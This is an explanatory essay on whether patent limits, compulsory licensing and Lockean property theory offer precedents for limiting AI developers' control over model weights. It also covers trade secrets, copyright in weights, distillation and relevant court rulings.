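# Patent limits and compulsory licensing as a precedent for limiting developers' control of AI

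## Patents, trade secrets and who controls an AI model

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but the state attaches limits to that right. The inventor must publish how the invention works, and the right ends after a fixed number of years. The state can also let others use the invention without the owner's consent, normally for payment.

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train models that many other people want to use, and they decide who may use them and how. Society may set conditions on an inventor's control of an invention, end that control after a fixed time and override it in an emergency. Whether it may do the same to an AI developer depends largely on what the developer holds, which for the most part is not a patent.

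### The basic terms

Efavirenz is an HIV medicine that the drug company Merck patented in the 1990s. GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and offered through its chatbot ChatGPT.

A patent is a right to exclude others. Merck's patents let it sue anyone who made or sold efavirenz without its permission, but Merck still needed approval from medicines regulators to sell the drug itself. If another firm had held a patent on a necessary manufacturing step, Merck would have needed that firm's permission too. Patents are also national, so an inventor must apply separately in each jurisdiction, as Calvin and Leung (2020) note in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper on the patent strategies of AI companies.

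Copyright protects what a human author expresses, such as a text, picture or computer program, from being copied. It covers the leaflet in a box of efavirenz but not the drug molecule. A licence is permission from the holder of a right to do something the right would otherwise forbid, as when a drug company allows another manufacturer to make its medicine.

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder keeps it secret. The law prohibits theft and breach of confidence, but it allows a rival to work out the secret by taking the product apart. Companies also keep their know-how to themselves. Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to make something work, and much of it never appears in patent documents. A drug company can hold a patent on a molecule and trade secrets about how to produce it cheaply.

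The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine who owns the weights. They explain that training starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data better. The resulting files hold billions of values, which separate software uses to calculate an answer to a user's question. Programmers can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, so anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

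### How a developer keeps control

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private. Customers sent requests to machines that OpenAI controlled, through either the chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and received text in return. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) places ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at the closed end of a range of openness because the public can reach them only through a chat window or an API. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their source code private, and closed developers generally treat their training data and methods as trade secrets.

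This gives a developer more direct power than a patent owner, who must find the infringer and go to court. A developer can close the user's account. OpenAI closed one in January 2024, after a political action committee backing US presidential candidate Dean Phillips used OpenAI's model to build an imitation of him that talked to voters.

Developers do not always keep their models on their own servers. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights from theft, points out that they answer customers' requests from rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many places. For many developers the trained model is the entire product, and a competitor who stole it could run it at almost no extra cost. Controlling a model therefore requires computer security and agreements with the firms that own the machines.

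A rival can also copy much of a model without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) warns that the copy can become a working substitute for the original. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 from published weights and ChatGPT's answers, and whose output resembled ChatGPT's. Secrecy offers little protection against distillation because developers have to show a model's answers to sell them, so they turn to contracts instead. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had similar clauses.

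Some developers publish their weights but try to keep some control through a licence. According to Nobel and his co-authors, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission, and it barred everyone from certain uses. Meta's experience with unofficial copies of Llama shows that control depends heavily on who possesses the weights. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices under a US copyright statute to sites that hosted the weights. Some recipients contested the notices, the copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up.

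### Copyright and the missing author

If weights qualified for copyright, a developer could sue anyone who copied them, including people with whom it had no contract. Henderson and Lemley think weights probably do not qualify, because American copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance on AI-generated works requires a human to have had "creative control" over a work and to have "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist.

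Henderson and Lemley apply that comparison to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, and they can push a model towards a political viewpoint by, for example, collecting texts that express it. But an automated process then sets the model's billions of numerical values, and the engineers mostly don't decide any particular one.

Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional, and the US statute denies copyright to any procedure, process or method of operation. But functionality alone doesn't rule out copyright, since every computer program is functional and programs still get copyright. American courts even protect object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs and hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, while weights are not. Their argument therefore still depends on authorship,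 and a court that gave the engineers more credit for their choices of data and method could rule that weights are protected by copyright.

A developer might claim copyright in the weights indirectly, for example as a compilation of its training data. But developers gather most of that data from the internet and do not own it, and taking whatever is available is hardly a creative selection. A developer could instead point to its own works that the model has memorised. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, because writers and artists are suing developers on the same theory, that models contain copies of their work. Copyright in the software that runs the model is more secure, but it helps little when a user can load the same weights with other software.

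In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Musser (2026) argues that weights lack the human authorship copyright requires because training is a mathematical process.

Without copyright, a developer must rely on its contracts, which bind only the people who agreed to them. If a customer posts GPT-4's answers online, a rival who never opened an account can train on them. In the United States, the federal copyright statute also overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and a promise not to copy material that copyright doesn't protect looks much like such a right. In 1996 a federal appeals court held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent, and many courts have followed it. Henderson and Lemley see other courts moving away from that position, so a term of use might be enforceable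 in some parts of the United States but not others. Writing in 2024, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms.

These doubts leave a developer's power to refuse access largely intact. They start to matter once weights or outputs have left its hands.

### Why patents cover little of a good model

Efavirenz is a single molecule, so a patent can describe its structure and how to make it in terms a competent chemist can follow. No comparably short description would let a competent engineer reproduce GPT-4.

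Musser gives two conditions for patenting an AI innovation in the United States. It must be specific enough to define in an application, and it must be more than an abstract idea, which a description of a new algorithm or model architecture may not be. Calvin and Leung note that the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to claim and enforce. Musser argues that most progress in AI could not be patented even under looser rules, because it comes from better data selection, heavy spending on computing, management technique and know-how. In his view, trade secret law is the only branch of intellectual property law that can protect each of these and the model weights they jointly produce.

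Large technology companies do hold AI patents, sometimes many. Microsoft had more machine-learning patents than any other company in the US from 2000 to 2015. Google, Amazon and Facebook also filed many, yet in 2014 they asked the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get. Calvin and Leung attribute the filing to self-defence, since a company that can countersue is a less attractive target. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, called the situation "mutually assured destruction" in 2013. A portfolio held for this purpose deters lawsuits from rivals and has little to do with who may use the company's models.

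Calvin and Leung wrote in 2020, when the leading companies still published much of their research. They left out trade secrets as too hard to study, but noted that public patent filings deter companies that prize secrecy. Musser, six years later, describes a technology industry that relies more and more on trade secret law. A developer can also use both patents and trade secrets in one product. It could patent a training technique, which would make the technique public, but keep the weights secret, so a reader of the patent would still not have the model.

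### What the courts have left open

No court has settled whether a developer owns copyright in its model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) finds no settled precedent and, citing Henderson and Lemley, considers copyright unlikely. The prevailing view is a prediction by scholars, based on guidance about AI outputs and on older software cases.

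A Chinese court has protected model weights in another way, under unfair competition law. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that redrew users' faces as manga characters. A rival company, Yiruike, released a similar effect less than two months later. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on appeal that Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters (weights) of Douyin's model without permission. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court found the two models highly identical in structure and in the data of particular layers, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court refused copyright protection but granted protection under unfair competition law because Douyin had invested heavily and Yiruike had breached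 the accepted ethics of the trade. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that China's highest court then put the case on a list meant to guide other courts. The ruling gives a Chinese developer a claim against a competitor that copies its model.

Courts have also begun to consider whether model weights contain copies of other people's works, a separate question from who owns the weights. In a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image model was itself an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats the two rulings as directly contradictory.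 They may differ partly because of the evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a tracker of AI lawsuits, notes that the London court had no proof of memorised pictures. Getty's appeal was pending in February 2026.

The US Copyright Office leans towards the Munich position and regards anything that weights contain as a fixed copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) objects that the Office cited no case for this. It adds that if a model did contain a copy in the legal sense, both creating and downloading the model would infringe copyright. Outsiders could then have firmer legal claims on a developer's weights than the developer has.

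### Publication and expiry

Anyone can read the patents on efavirenz. Once they end, any manufacturer with the skill and regulatory approval may make the drug, without any action by the former owner. Under the patent bargain, the view that society grants a patent in exchange for the invention and its public disclosure, the public granted the patents to gain this freedom to use the invention.

A trade secret has no fixed term and is not described in any public record. It lasts until somebody leaks it, works it out or publishes it, whereas patents and copyrights survive disclosure. Since 1984, the US Supreme Court has also treated trade secrets as property that the government may not take without compensation.

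An AI model held by its developer has the same two features. A state can end a drug company's monopoly by letting the patent lapse or by allowing others to use it, because the patent kept competitors out and the recipe is already public. If every AI patent had lapsed on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the weights would have stayed on the same machines, and OpenAI would still have decided who could use them.

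## The patent as a bargain with society, and the inventor's natural right

Whether patent law can serve as a precedent for AI depends partly on why society may limit a patent. Some lawyers and philosophers hold that a patent is a privilege that society grants, so society may set its terms. Others hold that inventors own what they make before any state is involved, and that the limits come from duties every owner has towards other people. An AI developer that never applied for a patent could answer the first argument by saying that it accepted no terms, but it would find it harder to escape duties that come with ownership itself.

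### The bargain step by step

The argument begins with cost. *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law* (Devlin, 2010) cites one estimate that an average drug costs more than $800 million to bring to market, and another that US regulators approve about one in every 10,000 compounds that companies set out to develop.

Copying an invention costs far less than developing it, because knowledge is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and its discoverer can hardly stop others from using it once they know it. In Devlin's example, drinking half of someone's Coke leaves them with less. If a rival learned how to make efavirenz, Merck would still know as much as before.

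Competition between manufacturers then pushes the price down towards the cost of making one more pill. A copier can survive at that price because it paid for no research. The inventor cannot recover what it spent, and a company that expects this will put less money into research, or none.

Inventors can protect themselves by keeping their methods secret, but then nobody else can build on the invention. In *An Economic Review of the Patent System*, a 1958 study for the US Senate, the economist Fritz Machlup adds that a secret may die with its inventor. Secrecy also makes an idea hard to sell. *Calculative Patents* describes a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer wants to see an idea before paying for it, but once the owner discloses the idea, anyone can use it freely, so the buyer no longer needs to pay.

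A patent is a bargain between society and an inventor. In return for the invention and its publication, the state stops competitors from using the invention for a limited time, now normally twenty years. Until the patent ends, consumers pay more, and some people who would have bought the product at a competitive price go without it. Economists call the value lost through these missed purchases deadweight loss.

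These premises show that inventors need some reward, but instead of granting patents, a state could pay a prize for each useful invention and let everyone make it immediately. Devlin replies that the taxes needed to fund prizes also distort the economy, and that people with no interest in a technology would have to pay for it. He also doubts that a prize for a discovery would persuade anyone to spend the additional money needed to turn it into a product.

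### How the bargain entered the law

Rulers granted exclusive rights to individual inventors from the fourteenth century. Machlup considers a statute passed by the Republic of Venice in 1474 probably the first patent law, because it promised such rights to inventors in general. The statute gave ten years of protection to anyone who made a new device in the city and reported it to the authorities. It also let the government use the device for its own needs.

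Other early grants had different terms. Bern gave an inventor named Zobell a permanent exclusive privilege in 1577. Some German princes weighed how useful and new an invention was against the higher prices people would pay for it. Some royal patents allowed the holder to do something that existing rules prohibited, without excluding anyone else. This could increase competition in a trade that a guild controlled.

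English monarchs gave their favourites monopolies over ordinary goods such as playing cards. Parliament declared such monopolies void in the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, but it allowed patents of up to fourteen years for the first and true inventor of a new manufacture, unless the patent harmed the state by raising prices at home or hurting trade. In exchange, the public mainly received a new industry. A written description of the invention became a normal condition of an English patent only in the eighteenth century.

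The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, lets Congress give inventors exclusive rights "for limited Times" to promote progress in science and the useful arts. Thomas Jefferson, who had helped run the first American patent board, argued in an 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson that someone who receives an idea takes nothing from the person who had it, just as one candle can light another without growing dimmer. He concluded that inventions cannot by nature be property, though society may grant exclusive rights in them to encourage invention.

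The Supreme Court adopted this account in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). Klarquist's *Public Policies Limiting Patents*, a law firm's digest of court rulings, quotes the Court's summary of Jefferson's view that a patent is "a reward, an inducement, to bring forth new knowledge" and that inventors have no natural right to one.

Historians of patent law disagree about how widely Jefferson's contemporaries shared his view of patents. Mossoff, in *Reevaluating the Patent “Privilege” in Historical Context*, argues that judges and scholars have relied on him too much. He writes that American law before the Civil War treated patents as civil rights that secured property, and justified them by the inventor's labour as well as by a social contract. *Power over the Patent Right* describes patents in the colonies, the early states and the first federal system as closer to modern regulatory benefits,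 and finds that they took on the features of ordinary property only in the mid-nineteenth century. It concludes that Congress may choose either model. Even if Mossoff is right about the founders, the natural right they had in mind might still have had limits.

### Four justifications and the limits they allow

Machlup sorted the arguments for patents into four theses, two based on justice and two on the public interest. Each allows society a different degree of control over the inventor, as the table shows.

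| Thesis | Why inventors should have patents | May society require publication? | May it end the right? | May it let others use the invention without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | People own their ideas, and unauthorised use is theft | The thesis gives no reason to | The thesis gives no reason to | No, unless ownership has limits of its own |
| Reward | Justice requires a return in proportion to the inventor's usefulness to society | Yes, if the reward takes account of it | Yes, once the inventor has had a fair return | Yes, with fair payment |
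| Incentive | Without extra profit, people would invent and invest too little | Yes, unless it deters too much invention | Yes, once a longer term would cost the public more than it brings | Yes, if future inventors can still expect enough profit |
| Exchange for secrets | Inventors would otherwise hide useful knowledge | Yes, since publication is the price of the patent | Yes, since the public paid for later free use | Yes, if the terms of the exchange allowed it |

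The reward thesis doesn't easily explain why the reward should be a patent. The philosopher Edwin Hettinger objected that people can deserve something for their labour without deserving property in its results. According to the Acton Institute (2007), he borrowed an example from Lawrence Becker, who pointed out that parents don't deserve property rights to their children. Hettinger added that a patent doesn't guarantee a reward of the right size. The Acton Institute's article accepts both points but still defends intellectual property, chiefly on the basis of the social bargain. If money can satisfy the inventor's claim, a compulsory licence with adequate remuneration is not unjust to the inventor.

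Under the incentive thesis, overriding a patent does little harm when the invention already exists. Letting every manufacturer make efavirenz would not have undone Merck's discovery of it. But if companies came to expect the same treatment for future drugs, they would have less reason to develop them. How much less depends on how much inventors rely on patents.

Machlup did not think anyone knew whether the patent system did more good than harm. The American car industry grew partly in spite of the basic Selden patent, and later partly because carmakers chose not to enforce their own patents. Switzerland and the Netherlands industrialised quickly while they had no patent laws, though they could copy inventions that other countries' patents had encouraged. Chemical and electronics firms testified that they could not maintain their laboratories without patents, but Machlup discounted this testimony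 as self-serving. He concluded that it would be irresponsible to recommend creating a patent system if none existed, and equally irresponsible to recommend that a country like the United States abolish the one it had. His evidence is now almost seventy years old, but his distinction is still useful: someone who cannot judge the whole system may still be able to judge a change to one of its terms.

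### Public franchise and bargain in the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has used the public-interest theses to decide cases. In *Oil States* (2018), a company that had lost a patent challenged inter partes review, a procedure in which the Patent Office reconsiders patents it has granted and can cancel them. The company argued that only a court could take its patent away. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, treating a patent as a public franchise, a right that exists because the government grants it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that when the Patent Office grants a patent, it takes "from the public rights of immense value" and gives them to the owner. The Court therefore held that the agency may later reconsider whether it should have granted the patent.

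That ruling concerned patents the Office should never have issued, and it did not decide what the government owes the owner of a valid patent when it lets others use the invention. The legal scholar Robin Feldman notes that the Court has quietly flagged the question whether patents are private property under the Takings Clause, the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

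In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Amgen's claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies were invalid. US law requires a patent to enable a skilled reader to make and use everything it claims. Amgen had defined the class by what the antibodies do and given the amino acid sequences of only 26, so other scientists would have had to find the rest by trial and error. The Court reasoned that a patent covering far more than it teaches readers to make would deprive the public of its side of the bargain.

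The Court has spoken differently about trade secrets. Gordon (1993) points out in *A Property Right in Self-Expression* that the Court cited the English philosopher John Locke when it ruled in 1984 that the Takings Clause protects them. An AI developer would rely on that ruling if a government demanded its model weights. Locke's argument therefore matters more for a company that depends on secrecy than for a patent owner.

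### Locke's labour argument

Locke wrote about acorns, apples and farmland in his *Second Treatise of Government*, and the application to inventions comes from later writers. Gordon reconstructs his argument as a claim about harm, which comes down to a few steps:

1. The earth belongs to humankind in common, and everyone may use it.
2. People's labour is their own.
3. Someone who gathers fruit from the common, or makes something out of it, joins their labour to that thing.
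4. A stranger who takes the thing also takes the labour, and so harms the labourer.
5. People have a duty not to harm one another.
6. The stranger must therefore leave the thing alone, and the labourer has property in it.

Gordon tests the argument by imagining a forest of wild apple trees. A woman has picked a pile of apples to take home, and a stranger takes them. Equally good apples are within easy reach, so he takes hers only to save himself the work of picking. He uses her as a means to his own comfort, which Gordon thinks is wrong whether or not one shares Locke's belief that God gave people the earth.

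Copying an invention, unlike taking an apple, leaves the owner with the original. Gordon answers that copying can still do harm. A composer who lives on royalties loses her income to an unauthorised copyist as surely as if he had stolen her food. Gordon also denies that the public has any right to the low prices that free copying would bring. If a patent is a bargain with society, its deadweight loss must be weighed against its benefits. In Gordon's reading of Locke, that loss doesn't count against the creator, because the people who go without have lost nothing they had a right to.

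The steps about labour are the weakest. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. Gordon replies that Locke protects only purposeful labour, which makes things more useful, and that Locke's other conditions rule out owning an ocean. Binns (2014) objects in *Justifying Patents* that patents conflict with property rights other people already hold. A patent on a pump stops a farmer from building one out of her own wood and iron. A theory that starts from respect for people's possessions has to explain why the inventor's claim should override hers.

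### "Enough, and as good"

Locke argued that labour creates property at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso.

Gordon derives the proviso from the argument's premises. The labourer's claim rests on the duty not to harm others, so it cannot give the labourer a right to harm them. If honouring the claim would damage other people's use of the common, the claim fails. Her test is whether a person denied access to a thing is less able to use the common than if the thing had never existed.

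Gordon argues that a new invention can fail that test. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody loses by being kept from something that would not otherwise have existed, but Gordon replies that an invention can change the world in which people have to live without it. She imagines an enzyme that greatly improves health. The authorities add it to the drinking water, and some people's bodies adapt so that they can no longer digest ordinary food without it. There is as much food as before, and the raw materials for the enzyme are plentiful. But if the inventor can stop others from making it, these people will starve, which would not have happened if the enzyme had never been invented. Gordon concludes that the inventor has no natural right to exclude them.

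She gives a less extreme case from mathematics. Once a society has adopted Arabic numerals, a mathematician confined to Roman ones can contribute almost nothing, even with everything earlier mathematicians had. In both cases people have come to depend on the invention. The proviso does not help someone who only wants the invention, however much they would benefit from it.

Gordon's reading of Locke produces most of the limits that patent law contains:

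- **Expiry.** Every creator builds on earlier work. If property in ideas lasted for ever, later creators would have to trace and pay a growing number of owners, some of whom would refuse. Gordon infers that each generation must have some free use of what earlier ones made. Nozick, too, argued from the proviso to a time limit on patents.
- **Use without consent, for payment.** Suppose one person had invented the symphony, and the form made every musician $100 richer. The inventor could not own it outright, because composers need it and have no equally good substitute. But a law could let everyone use it for a fee of up to $100, which would leave no musician worse off than before. Gordon suggests a compulsory licence for such cases, although she expects that officials would find it hard and expensive to work out what each user gained.
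- **Emergencies.** Locke's natural law includes a duty to share one's plenty with people in extreme need, provided that one's own survival is not at risk.
- **Waste.** Owners may not let useful things perish. Gordon suggests that this might forbid a misanthrope who had discovered a cure for cancer to destroy her notes.

These limits require different things of the owner. The proviso takes away the inventor's right to stop others from copying but does not oblige the inventor to help them, so a rival could make the enzyme but could not demand an explanation of the process. The duty to people in extreme need goes further, since it gives them a claim on what the owner has. When the essential part of an invention is secret, the freedom to copy may be of little use, and only the duty to share would cover the secret.

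How much the proviso limits owners depends on whether it protects each person or people in general. Many commentators think it is satisfied if property makes non-owners better off on the whole, a standard that a rich market economy easily meets. Gordon thinks it requires that each individual have as much and as good as before, a reading she calls somewhat controversial. In support, she cites Locke's concern with what each person inherits and his view that people cannot sell some goods, such as their freedom, at any price. On the aggregate reading, the person who needs the enzyme has no complaint as long as most people gain from the system that lets its inventor withhold it. A defender of strong property rights who accepts Locke therefore still has to argue for the aggregate reading.

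Locke himself wanted authors' rights to expire. Zemer's *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean* discusses a memorandum Locke wrote in 1694 against the monopoly of the Stationers' Company, the London booksellers' guild, which held printing rights indefinitely. Locke thought it reasonable to end a purchaser's property in a living author's work after a set period, and suggested 50 or 70 years from the author's death or the first printing. His reasons were largely practical. The monopoly made books expensive and badly printed, and good books went out of print because someone who held the rights without using them could stop others from printing. The memorandum concerns books rather than inventions, and it does not derive the time limit from the labour argument. Still, it shows that the philosopher people cite most often for strong intellectual property did not think it unjust for such rights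 to expire.

### How much readers learn from patents

Devlin argues that the public learns little from what inventors publish, and if he is right, the exchange-for-secrets thesis fails. Many patents describe the invention too vaguely for a reader to reproduce it, and he considers information technology the worst field. Engineers also avoid reading patents, because there are too many to search cheaply and because US courts can triple the damages against a company that knew it was infringing. Devlin cites a 2009 study by Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley, which found that companies sued for infringement generally hadn't known they were using patented technology.

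Devlin also argues that an inventor who can sell a product without revealing how it works has little reason to exchange a secret that could be kept indefinitely for twenty years of protection. Inventors therefore mostly patent things that rivals could work out from the product. The law professor Jeanne Fromer had defended disclosure by imagining that the Wright brothers could patent the aeroplane without describing it. In her example, they run the only airline and hide the machinery inside its casing, and aviation stalls. Devlin answers that if the brothers could have hidden their invention so well, they would never have applied for a patent. Machlup had made much the same point in 1958, arguing that the secrets disclosed in patents would soon have come out anyway, perhaps before the patents expired.

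There are several replies, and Devlin accepts some of them. He concedes that pharmaceutical patents do teach their readers. Machlup noted that a published patent can give ideas to engineers in other industries, who would never have taken the product apart, though he thought a public agency could collect such knowledge without patents. Courts can also demand better descriptions. Devlin complained in 2010 that the enablement rule was ineffective in practice, but Amgen has since lost valuable claims under it. Still, a stricter rule cannot attract inventors who prefer secrecy, and it may drive more inventors away from patenting.

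Devlin illustrates that risk with an inventor whose rivals would need perhaps five years to figure out how her product works. She would prefer a patent, but the duty to publish would make copying easier, so she keeps the invention secret. The public gets no description of it, and the weaker protection of secrecy reduces the reward for inventing. Devlin nevertheless wants to keep the disclosure rules. He expects that if inventors could patent without explaining anything, some would make their products needlessly complicated so that nobody could learn from them.

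On this account, the public mainly gains the invention itself from a patent. Publication is a useful by-product, but encouraging invention should take priority when the two conflict. The case for expiry still holds, because the public pays higher prices for a time and expects to use the invention freely afterwards. The argument that patents are granted in exchange for secrets that would otherwise stay hidden is much weaker.

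### Whether society made a contract

In *Patent Law and the Assurance Game*, Ghosh (2005) attacks the idea of a bargain more directly. He calls the social contract a fiction and argues that it cannot explain the unusual relationship between government and property that patents involve. The public never negotiated with Merck, for example, and no consumer agreed to pay more for its drug efavirenz.

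Ghosh proposes treating patent law as regulation, and models it with the assurance game. In the usual illustration, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but only if they can rely on the other to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. In one version of Ghosh's game, players each receive 5 units per round if they cooperate and 3 if they have fallen out. After each round there is an even chance of another, so the expected total is 10 units for lasting cooperation and 6 for lasting conflict. People who expect cooperation have good reason to cooperate, and rules can create that expectation. Ghosh uses the game to show how patent law regulates both the process of invention and the market for its products.

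Defenders of the bargain can point out that a patent is less fictional than a social contract among all citizens. An identifiable inventor applies, discloses the invention and receives a document in return. The Federalist Society's *The Public Contract Basis of Intellectual Property Rights* quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who described patents in these terms in *Grant v. Raymond* (1832). The legal scholar Orin Kerr has also modelled patents as private contracts. This argument fits inventors better than consumers, who had no say except through their legislature.

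The idea of a bargain can also be used to test whether a rule is fair, even if nobody ever made such a bargain. US law extends some drug patents by up to five years to make up for time lost while regulators review the drug. Morten argues in *The Second Patent Bargain* that each extension should count as a second bargain with the public, which raises the question of what the public receives in return.

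Whether patents are contracts or regulation affects how freely a state may change their terms. If they are regulation, Congress can weaken them as a matter of policy, subject to whatever the Takings Clause requires, whereas a contract binds the government too. Marshall wanted the United States to "execute the contract fairly" once the public had received its full benefit. On his view, a state may write a shorter term or a compulsory licence into future patents, but an inventor who has already published could fairly object if the state imposed either one afterwards.

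## Whether the bargain binds AI developers who rely on secrecy

A company that keeps its model weights secret can argue that it never entered the patent bargain. Merck accepted the terms of its efavirenz patents, including expiry and compulsory licensing, by applying for them. The AI company has neither applied for a patent nor published its weights, so if those terms are accepted in exchange for a patent, they do not bind it.

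The objection gets stronger when one compares how patents and secrecy affect rivals. Merck's patents stopped other firms from making efavirenz even if they had discovered it on their own, whereas OpenAI's secrecy doesn't stop anyone from training a model as good as GPT-4 by their own efforts. A patent, unlike a secret, takes away a freedom that everybody else had, which is a reason to keep it short and let the state override it. Patent law also treats secrecy as a lawful choice, since nobody has to apply for a patent.

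This defeats the argument that developers agreed to the terms of patent law, but it leaves open whether society may set terms of its own. If patents are a form of regulation, as Ghosh thinks, Merck's agreement never mattered much. But a state that wants to limit a developer's control then needs another reason, which might be the legal protection that developers enjoy, the public material they train on, or how their models affect other people.

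### Trade secret law as a benefit from the state

Even developers that don't depend on patents use the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Musser notes that AI companies rely heavily on employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements, and these are worth little unless a court will enforce them. A state that supplies this protection could attach conditions to it, as it does with patents.

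One such condition is that the law denies secrecy where it does particular harm. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress, would have removed the trade secret privilege for algorithms in criminal proceedings, so that a company could not use it to keep a defendant from examining the software. A legislature could also protect a secret for only a set number of years, or only if the owner deposits a description with a regulator.

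But every business gets this benefit. The law protects a bakery's recipe from a dishonest employee, and the police protect its ovens from burglars, but neither service entitles the state to give the ovens to a competitor. The argument supports conditions that a state could reasonably place on trade secrets in general, but singling out AI requires a further reason.

Withdrawing trade secret protection would let engineers take their know-how to rivals more freely. But the model weights would stay on the developer's servers, and hacking in to take them would still be a crime.

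### Published work and publicly funded research

Developers train their models on other people's text and pictures, often without permission or payment. If a model's value comes partly from the public, the public might claim a say in how the developer uses it.

The usual defence of training AI on published work is that people learn from it too, without owing a fee to every author they read. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, examines two attempts by James McIntyre to restrict training without restricting human learning. McIntyre first supposes that creators hold something like a patent on their work, strong enough to forbid others from learning from it. Human readers would be exempt because their freedom of thought outweighs this right, while a model has no such freedom. But McIntyre comes to doubt that authorship gives anyone so strong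 a right, and he prefers an analogy with art galleries, which may let visitors look but forbid photography. Similarly, the owner of a website may admit human readers and exclude the programs that collect training data.

Bozenhard objects that this right belongs to the gallery, not to the artist. Most artists have little power to negotiate with the sites that show their work, and the sites' owners may want the data for themselves. Meta trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse.

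Bozenhard suggests a different basis for treating people and models differently. We can praise or blame a writer for how she uses other people's work and ask her to explain herself, which makes no sense with a model. He calls this inspirational responsibility and admits that the matching property right still has to be worked out. An obvious objection is that engineers choose the training data, and we can hold them responsible. Bozenhard answers that responsibility might then be spread too widely, but companies are routinely held responsible for the joint work of many employees.

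If creators have a claim, it is to payment or to a right of refusal. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model has no obvious reason to demand that other companies be allowed to run it. A claim by the public as a whole needs an argument like the one Thomas Paine made about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine held that the earth originally belonged to everyone, and that farmers own the value their work adds but not the ground itself, so landowners owe everyone else a ground rent. He proposed to collect it when property passed to heirs, and to pay each person a lump sum at 21 and a yearly amount from the age of 50. By analogy, AI developers might owe a tax. But Paine left the farms with their owners, so his argument doesn't support opening up the models.

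AI developers also draw on earlier work, as every inventor does. This is one of Gordon's reasons for thinking that rights in inventions should expire, but it would be a poor reason to make only one inventor hand over her notes.

Public funding for research gives the state a stronger claim if it set terms in advance. US law lets federal agencies require licences, in some circumstances, for patented inventions their grants paid for, because the grants carried that condition. Much of the university research behind today's models carried no condition that would give the government rights over a company's model weights. Researchers published it for anyone to use, and a government cannot easily demand something in return afterwards. It can still attach terms to future grants and to any computing time or data it offers developers.

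### Control with large effects on other people

Someone whose control over a thing greatly affects others may have to justify that control, however they acquired it. Locke's proviso is one version of this idea, and it does not depend on a patent or contract.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version specific to AI, although he is wary of central regulators. He argues that even a society built on classical liberal principles may limit catastrophic misuse of new abilities. Advanced AI could perform any intellectual task that a person can do with a computer, including fraud and cyberattacks, and because it is software, it can repeat the harm on a huge scale. He estimates that whatever it can do at high cost now will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Researchers also don't fully understand how it works.

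Ball then lists precautions for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as watching for illicit requests, making the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and letting the government test it before release. On this account, a developer bears these duties because it is the one able to carry them out, whether or not it accepted a bargain.

The argument from large effects supports safety standards, testing and reporting, and in a serious enough case an order to stop. It gives less support to the other limits in patent law. A power company affects everyone in its city, which is a good reason to inspect its lines but a poor reason to make it publish its engineers' notes. Large effects are also no reason to end a developer's control on a fixed date. They could justify giving others access to a model if people came to depend on it and could not replace it, as with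 the enzyme in Gordon's example, but that dependence would have to be shown for the particular model.

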